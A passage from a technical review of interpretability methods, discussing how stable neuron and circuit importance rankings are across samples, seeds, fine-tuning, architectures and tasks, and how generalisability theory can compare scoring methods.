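*RACE* (2026) gives an idea of how many inputs a neuron ranking can need before it settles. It used 378 programming problems to select the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer of a Qwen model. A selection from 10 of these problems had an overlap of 0.58 with the full selection, rising to 0.82 with 100 problems and 0.92 with 300. Because the smaller sets were part of the full set, selections from independent samples of the same size would overlap less. The study scores neurons by their "functional consistency", so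 rankings by causal effect may settle faster or more slowly.

Other evidence is mixed. Eswar and colleagues' ranking of weight rows by integrated gradients was nearly the same with 8 passages as with 128, but the ranking of neurons by their exact effect on reasoning was almost unrelated between two halves of the data. Nobody seems to have measured the CV of exact neuron effects across a range of tasks, or how much sets of neurons chosen by exact effects change when the prompts are rephrased.

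### Checking the scores on a new dataset

A researcher can measure most of this variation on their own data:

1. **Plan the sample.** Score the units on a few dozen inputs, save the effect on each input, and use the CVs of the most important units to estimate how many inputs are necessary. Set some inputs aside for measuring the final effects.
2. **Resample.** Run the bootstrap, drawing whole templates if there are any. Record an interval for each unit's score and how often the unit is in the selected set.
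3. **Rephrase.** Write several templates that differ in grammar as well as wording, and score each one separately before pooling them. If a unit's scores differ between templates by more than their standard errors can explain, report them separately. Then select units without one of the templates and test them on it.
4. **Shift the domain.** Compute the scores again on another kind of text or image, and test the original selection there against random units from the same layers. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) includes both kinds of check in its protocol for neurons chosen by a probe, and treats an overlap near zero between datasets as a warning sign. Before calling a drop in performance a failure, compare it with the variation under the bootstrap, as Rai and colleagues do.
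5. **Vary the settings.** First keep the replacement value, patching direction and outcome measure fixed, and change only the approximation, such as the number of steps. Then change the intervention itself and report those results as different effects.
6. **Report intervals.** Give the mean effects on the inputs set aside in step 1, in the units of the output and with 95% intervals. State the number of inputs and templates, and give the size of the selected set along with any overlap figure.

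## Whether results carry over to other architectures and tasks

The numbering of neurons within a hidden layer is arbitrary, because swapping two of them, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Neuron 512 in one network therefore need not correspond to neuron 512 in another. Similar neurons will have different numbers in two networks of the same design trained from different random weights (different training seeds), and networks of different designs may not even have the same number of layers. A researcher has to decide what could carry over between networks before testing whether it does.

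| What might carry over | Between which networks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The same units | One network before and after fine-tuning (further training) | Select units before, ablate them after, and compare the damage with that from freshly selected units and from random units in the same layers |
| Units with the same function | Networks with different seeds or designs | Match units on one dataset, then compare the matched units' scores on another |
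| The distribution of effects over layers | Networks of any depth | Compare the share of the effect at each relative depth |
| The ranking of scoring methods | Any set of networks | Run every method on every network and dataset, then check the ranking on networks left out |

### Putting scores on a common scale

Raw effects from different networks are rarely comparable. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in five sizes of GPT-2. They measured the probability of the pronoun that goes against a profession's stereotype, divided by the probability of the pronoun that fits it. After "The nurse said that", the ratio of "he" to "she" was about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised it to 13.1, a relative increase of about 93. The average relative increase over many professions and sentence templates ranged from 97 to 225 across the five models. In a GPT-2 small with random weights, it was 0.12.

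Dividing a unit's effect by the effect of patching all units gives its share of the total only on a scale where separate effects add up. In the largest model Vig and colleagues studied, the effects of patching neurons one at a time summed to 2.9, while patching them all together had an effect of 225. They concluded that neurons amplify each other's effects.

Much of that gap could come from measuring effects as a ratio, because contributions to a ratio multiply. A hundred neurons that each multiply the ratio by 1.05 have separate effects that sum to 5, but together they multiply it by about 131. In the smallest model, the measured figures were 6.8 and 131. The logarithm of the ratio is the logit difference between the two pronouns, and on that scale the hundred neurons' effects would add up.

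Percentile ranks remove the scale. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, rank each neuron's properties against those of other neurons in its layer, which lets them compare layers and models. But even a network with random weights has a 99th percentile, so a percentile should appear next to the effect size.

Comparisons between networks should select the same fraction of units in each, not the same number. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons and GPT-2 medium has 98,304, so the top 100 are 0.27% of the first and 0.10% of the second. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that circuits for the same task tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between circuit size and model size. Any single cut-off can favour one network, so it is safer to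 plot the joint effect of the top units as the fraction grows. In GPT-2 small, for example, Vig and colleagues needed to patch only 4% of the neurons to match the effect of patching all of them.

### The same units after more training

Fine-tuning may change which units are important, even though each unit keeps its index. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on arithmetic questions with three numbers until it answered about 40% of them correctly. The later MLP layers had little effect at the last position of the question before fine-tuning but a large effect afterwards, so a list of important layers from the original model would have missed them. Stolfo et al. scored whole layers, so their results don't show how much the ranking of neurons changed.

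Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit of attention heads and MLP layers that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which predicted the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that function late in training while a different head gained it. The model's performance stayed about the same.

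The model's overall procedure was more stable than the individual heads that carried it out. For indirect object identification, Tigges and colleagues worked out which types of head pass information to which others at the end of training. They then identified the heads of each type again at other checkpoints and found that generally more than 50% of the effect passed through them. This was also true in larger Pythia models, although the smallest model's circuit lacked one type of head that the others used. Scores tied to specific head numbers would have become outdated even though the model still solved the task in much the same way.

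Tigges and colleagues point out that all the Pythia models share a design and training data. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* later tested five models and found that their tendency to use the same components for different inputs appears early in training and then weakens.

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested units on words that they taught the models only after choosing the units. In two Qwen3-VL models, which accept both images and text, they used attribution patching and three other methods to find activations that control whether a verb is singular or plural. Then they taught the models pairs of invented nouns, training only the vectors that represent the new words. For some nouns the text showed which form was singular, and for others only pictures did.

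The interventions chosen beforehand also changed the verb after the invented nouns, and their effects did not differ significantly between the two ways of learning (p = 0.65). Showing that the effects are equal would require a narrow interval around zero for the difference. The rest of the network was frozen, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works on new inputs but does not test whether it survives retraining. Both models come from the same family.

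### Matching units across training seeds

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through each copy and correlated every neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the other copies. The best of 98,304 correlations will be fairly high even without a real counterpart, so they subtracted a baseline:

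excess correlation of neuron i = average over the other copies of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation with neuron j, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation with a random mixture of the neurons in a layer. If individual neurons had no special status, the mixtures would correlate just as strongly and the excess would be near zero.

A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons (1.3%) were universal, as were a similar share in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The copies of each model had the same design and training data, so the shares are probably lower for networks that differ in more than their random seeds.

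These figures depend heavily on the threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search at three checkpoints in the training of five GPT-2 small models. At the last checkpoint, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

Two neurons that respond to the same inputs can still have different effects, because their outgoing weights may differ. Nandan and colleagues found that zeroing universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing non-universal ones. They describe the comparison set as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the total, and report that zeroing it had minimal effect. That would be very surprising, because zeroing a random 30% of weight rows ruined every language model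 in the earlier comparison of scores. The set may have been smaller, since their methods section calls it "control" neurons. Until that is clear, the experiment is weak evidence of how much more a universal neuron matters than an ordinary one.

Gurnee and colleagues found similar causal effects in two networks of different sizes. When they raised the activation of a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, the model became less certain of its next word, while the ranking of the true next word hardly changed. Raising the activation of a neuron in the layer before made the model more certain. GPT-2 small also has a pair of neurons with opposing effects, and the contrast between them is even stronger.

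Neither study compared the causal scores of matched neurons across the two networks. A researcher could do this by matching neurons on one dataset, scoring them on another, and correlating the scores across pairs. Shuffling the partners within each layer would give the correlation expected from depth alone. The researcher could also match neurons by their causal effects, measured on every input, instead of by their activations.

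Duplicate neurons complicate this comparison. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons in one model that respond to the start-of-text marker, and their method lets several neurons share the same best match. If one network uses three neurons for a function that another performs with one, the neurons' scores will differ. Patching all the neurons in each group of duplicates at the same time avoids the problem.

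Disagreement between two networks suggests a real difference only if it is larger than the disagreement between repeated runs on the same network. *Induction Meets Biology* ran its search for important components five times on each of two protein language models. Of the attention heads found in any run, 83% in one model and 82% in the other were found in at least four. For neurons, the figures were 36% and 18%, so a 30% overlap between two networks' neurons could be as high as the method allows.

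For correlations there is a simple correction:

corrected correlation = correlation between networks / √(r₁ · r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between repeated measurements within each network. If both are 0.6 and the matched units' scores have a correlation of 0.3 between networks, the corrected figure is 0.5.

Matching is unnecessary if the design fixes each part's role. In *THEIA*, Li (2026) built a small network with separate modules for arithmetic, ordering, sets and logic. Patching the ordering module's output changed the answer from "true" to "unknown" in all 4,898 tested pairs across five seeds. But each module outputs a vector of 128 numbers, and its individual coordinates may not correspond across seeds.

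Comparisons of attention heads are becoming more detailed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares nine seeds of Pythia-14M to test whether similar heads arise at similar times and in similar places. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) calls such points of comparison "axes of correspondence". It aims for a family tree of models that would predict which of them share a mechanism, and in what respect.

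### Where in the network the effects occur

Comparing how effects are distributed over layers doesn't require matching individual units between models, only a common measure of depth, such as the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Vig and colleagues averaged the effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer, where a neuron is one coordinate of the vector passed from layer to layer, measured at the profession word. In every size of GPT-2, the word embeddings and the first layer had by far the largest effects, with a small second rise in the middle layers.

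None of five other language models had this pattern. In most, the effects declined gradually, and in Transformer-XL they rose through the first third of the layers. Vig and colleagues had no convincing explanation. The results for attention heads were more consistent, with a few heads accounting for most of the effect in GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet. In BERT, which fills in masked words, whether a few heads accounted for most of the effect depended on how the researchers scored multi-word answers.

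*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson et al., 2021) applied the same method to subject-verb agreement, with 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In GPT-2, when the verb came straight after the subject, neuron effects increased towards the top layers. When even one adverb came between them, the effects peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Both patterns appeared in all sizes of GPT-2 and in Transformer-XL. XLNet showed only the second pattern, for all six structures.

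Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two agreement mechanisms and XLNet has one, perhaps because XLNet sees words in many different orders during training. A simpler possible explanation is the position where they intervened. In GPT-2's last layer, only the state at the final word affects the prediction. The effect's fall to zero suggests that the researchers overwrote neurons at the subject, which is the final word only when the verb comes next. XLNet normally predicts a word at a position reserved for it, so the subject is never at the position that produces the output. The same mechanism could therefore give two patterns in GPT-2 and one in XLNet. A researcher could test this by patching every position, or by patching the subject and the final word separately.

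### Carrying units over to another task

Finlayson and colleagues also compared which neurons ranked in the top 5% of each layer for different sentence structures. In layer 21 of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, structures with similar grammar shared more of these neurons. However, for each model they showed the layer that best fitted their expectations, which makes the fit look better than it would in a layer chosen in advance.

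Different structures shared fewer neurons in XLNet than in the other two models, even though XLNet's effects followed the same pattern across layers for every structure. Two tasks can therefore have the same layer pattern but depend on largely different neurons.

Ablation gives a more direct test than overlap. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model did another, and compared pairs of tasks within one domain, such as language, with pairs from different domains. It excluded same-task cases, where damage would be unsurprising. The 19.6-point drop on language tasks reported earlier is therefore evidence that important neurons carry over within a domain, while the 0.4-point drop suggests that few carry over between domains.

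The raw drop also depends on how fragile the second task is. Dividing it by the drop from ablating the second task's own top neurons puts it on a common scale:

transfer from A to B = damage to B from A's units / damage to B from B's own units

Both selections need the same number of units per layer, and random units from the same layers provide the baseline. A ratio near 1 means A's units matter to B about as much as B's own. If the denominator is small, the ratio is too unstable to be useful.

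A group of units may also transfer even when its members' separate scores do not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses a design that can detect this. It selects 12 neurons on one prompt, six with the largest measured effects and six from the gradient-based ranking, so that neurons that are weak alone can still be included. It then measures all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and tests the same 12 on rephrased prompts and other questions.

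### Repeating a procedure on other networks

Many studies that test several architectures compute new scores for each network, as the tests of COAR did, so they show only that the procedure works on other architectures.

Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, did this with four image networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50V2, MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt-tiny. They found the critical neurons for each class by cutting outgoing connections and testing the effects for significance, as two of them later did in C-SWAP. They then masked a share of these neurons in every layer, starting with the highest-ranked. Averaged over ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell drastically in all four networks before 20% of the critical neurons were masked, and it fell fastest in ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2.

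The main experiment has no random masks for comparison. Removing units from every layer at once can ruin a network no matter which units are removed, so the same result in four architectures may partly reflect how fragile all four are to such removal.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated one circuit analysis in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Ablating the 20 top-ranked parts of each circuit lowered faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06, while ablating control sets left it between 0.58 and 0.76. The agreement across four model families is good evidence that the procedure finds parts that matter, but it doesn't show that those parts do the same thing in each model.

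### A factorial test of scoring methods

A researcher with a new network mainly needs to know which scoring method to use, and the best method can change with the network. LRP did worse than integrated gradients on the smaller Llama models but better on Qwen. In *MIB*, exact edge patching was the best method on one model and poor on another.

In a factorial test, researchers run every method on every combination of architecture and dataset. They then split the variation in the results into parts, using generalisability theory, which psychologists developed for judging test scores. Four of the parts affect the ranking of methods:

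- V_m: lasting differences between methods
- V_ma: differences that depend on the architecture
- V_md: differences that depend on the dataset
- V_r: everything else, including random noise

A dataset that is harder for all methods equally changes their scores but not their order. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' writing, therefore leaves such shifts out when only the ranking matters. With n_a architectures and n_d datasets, the generalisability coefficient is

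G = V_m / (V_m + V_ma/n_a + V_md/n_d + V_r/(n_a·n_d))

It estimates how strongly the methods' average scores would correlate with those from a repeat of the experiment on new architectures and new datasets. Take invented variances of V_m = 0.010, V_ma = 0.006, V_md = 0.004 and V_r = 0.010. For 3 architectures and 4 datasets,

G = 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.002 + 0.001 + 0.00083) = 0.72

The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two methods' averages that would be significant at the 5% level. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies the size of benchmarks, calculates it as 1.96·√(2E), where E is the sum of the last three terms in the denominator of G.

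| Architectures | Datasets | Runs per method | G | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.83 | 0.12 |

In this example, doubling the number of architectures raises G more than doubling the number of datasets, for the same number of runs, because the methods' results depend more on the architecture than on the dataset. With only three architectures, G cannot exceed 0.83, however many datasets are used. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), an audit of the brands that chatbots recommend, uses a similar formula to decide whether to add models or repeat the queries more often.

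One rule of thumb sets a minimum of 0.80 for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for decisions about groups, and *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to language models. Choosing one scoring method is a decision about an individual, so the 0.80 minimum applies. Even at 0.81, the experiment can separate two methods only if they differ by at least 0.14, and two methods drawn at random from this example differ by only about 0.11 on average.

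### Estimating the coefficient

The variances come from an analysis of variance. Write MS for the mean square of each part, which is its sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom. Then

V_r = MS_r

V_ma = (MS_ma − MS_r) / n_d

V_md = (MS_md − MS_r) / n_a

V_m = (MS_m − MS_ma − MS_md + MS_r) / (n_a·n_d)

Sampling error can make an estimate negative. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, sets negative estimates to zero, as is usual. With only one run per combination of method, architecture and dataset, V_r mixes random noise with real effects specific to that combination. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs per combination to separate the two.

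G is uncertain when there are few methods to compare. With five methods in the 3-by-4 design, an estimate of 0.72 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.97, even if the other three variances are known exactly and the methods' scores follow a normal distribution. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compared language models across four benchmarks and four ways of running the models, reported a coefficient of 0.25 with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

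The coefficient also depends on which methods are compared. The C-SWAP comparison in the section on low-compute scores covers six pruning methods and four networks, and its published results give a coefficient of 0.88. Without C-SWAP, the coefficient for the other five methods is 0.46. The results reliably show that C-SWAP is the best of the six, but they are weak evidence for the order of the other five. Each network was tested on only one dataset, so the results can't separate the effect of the network from the effect of the dataset.

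Adding test items hardly improves the coefficient when most of the error comes from another source. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined a probe-based comparison of four language models. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance, and the coefficient was 0.018. It would rise to just 0.021 with unlimited test items, but to 0.541 with unlimited variation in the text placed around each item.

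### Model families and held-out architectures

Dividing V_ma by the number of architectures assumes that the architectures are independent samples. Models from one family usually share a basic design, a tokenizer and much of their training data, so a method that suits one probably suits the others.

Suppose that 0.005 of the 0.006 in V_ma comes from differences between families and 0.001 from differences within them. The table shows what happens with four datasets.

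| Models | G for new families |
|---|---|
| Six from one family | 0.60 |
| Two from each of three families | 0.75 |
| One from each of six families | 0.81 |

A researcher who tests six models from one family and treats them as independent would get a coefficient of about 0.90 instead of 0.60. Within a single family, a method's advantage that holds across families looks the same as one that holds only in that family, so both are included in V_m.

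A researcher who will use only the three architectures tested can treat them as fixed, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* advises for a specific set of models. The differences that depend on the architecture then count as part of what the researcher wants to know, and G in the 3-by-4 design rises from 0.72 to 0.87. The higher figure can't support a claim about other architectures.

Most users have only one network and one dataset. In the 3-by-4 design, the methods' average scores would correlate at only 0.49 with their measured scores on one new architecture and one new dataset. Unlimited testing would raise this to at most 0.58, because a single result also depends on the particular network and data, and on noise.

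A more direct check is to hold out each family in turn. The researcher chooses the methods' settings, such as the replacement value and the number of integration steps, using only the remaining families, then runs every method on the held-out family with those settings fixed. For each held-out family, they report the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the methods, and how much worse the predicted best method did than the actual best. If the top methods are nearly equal, this difference is small and a wrong prediction matters little.
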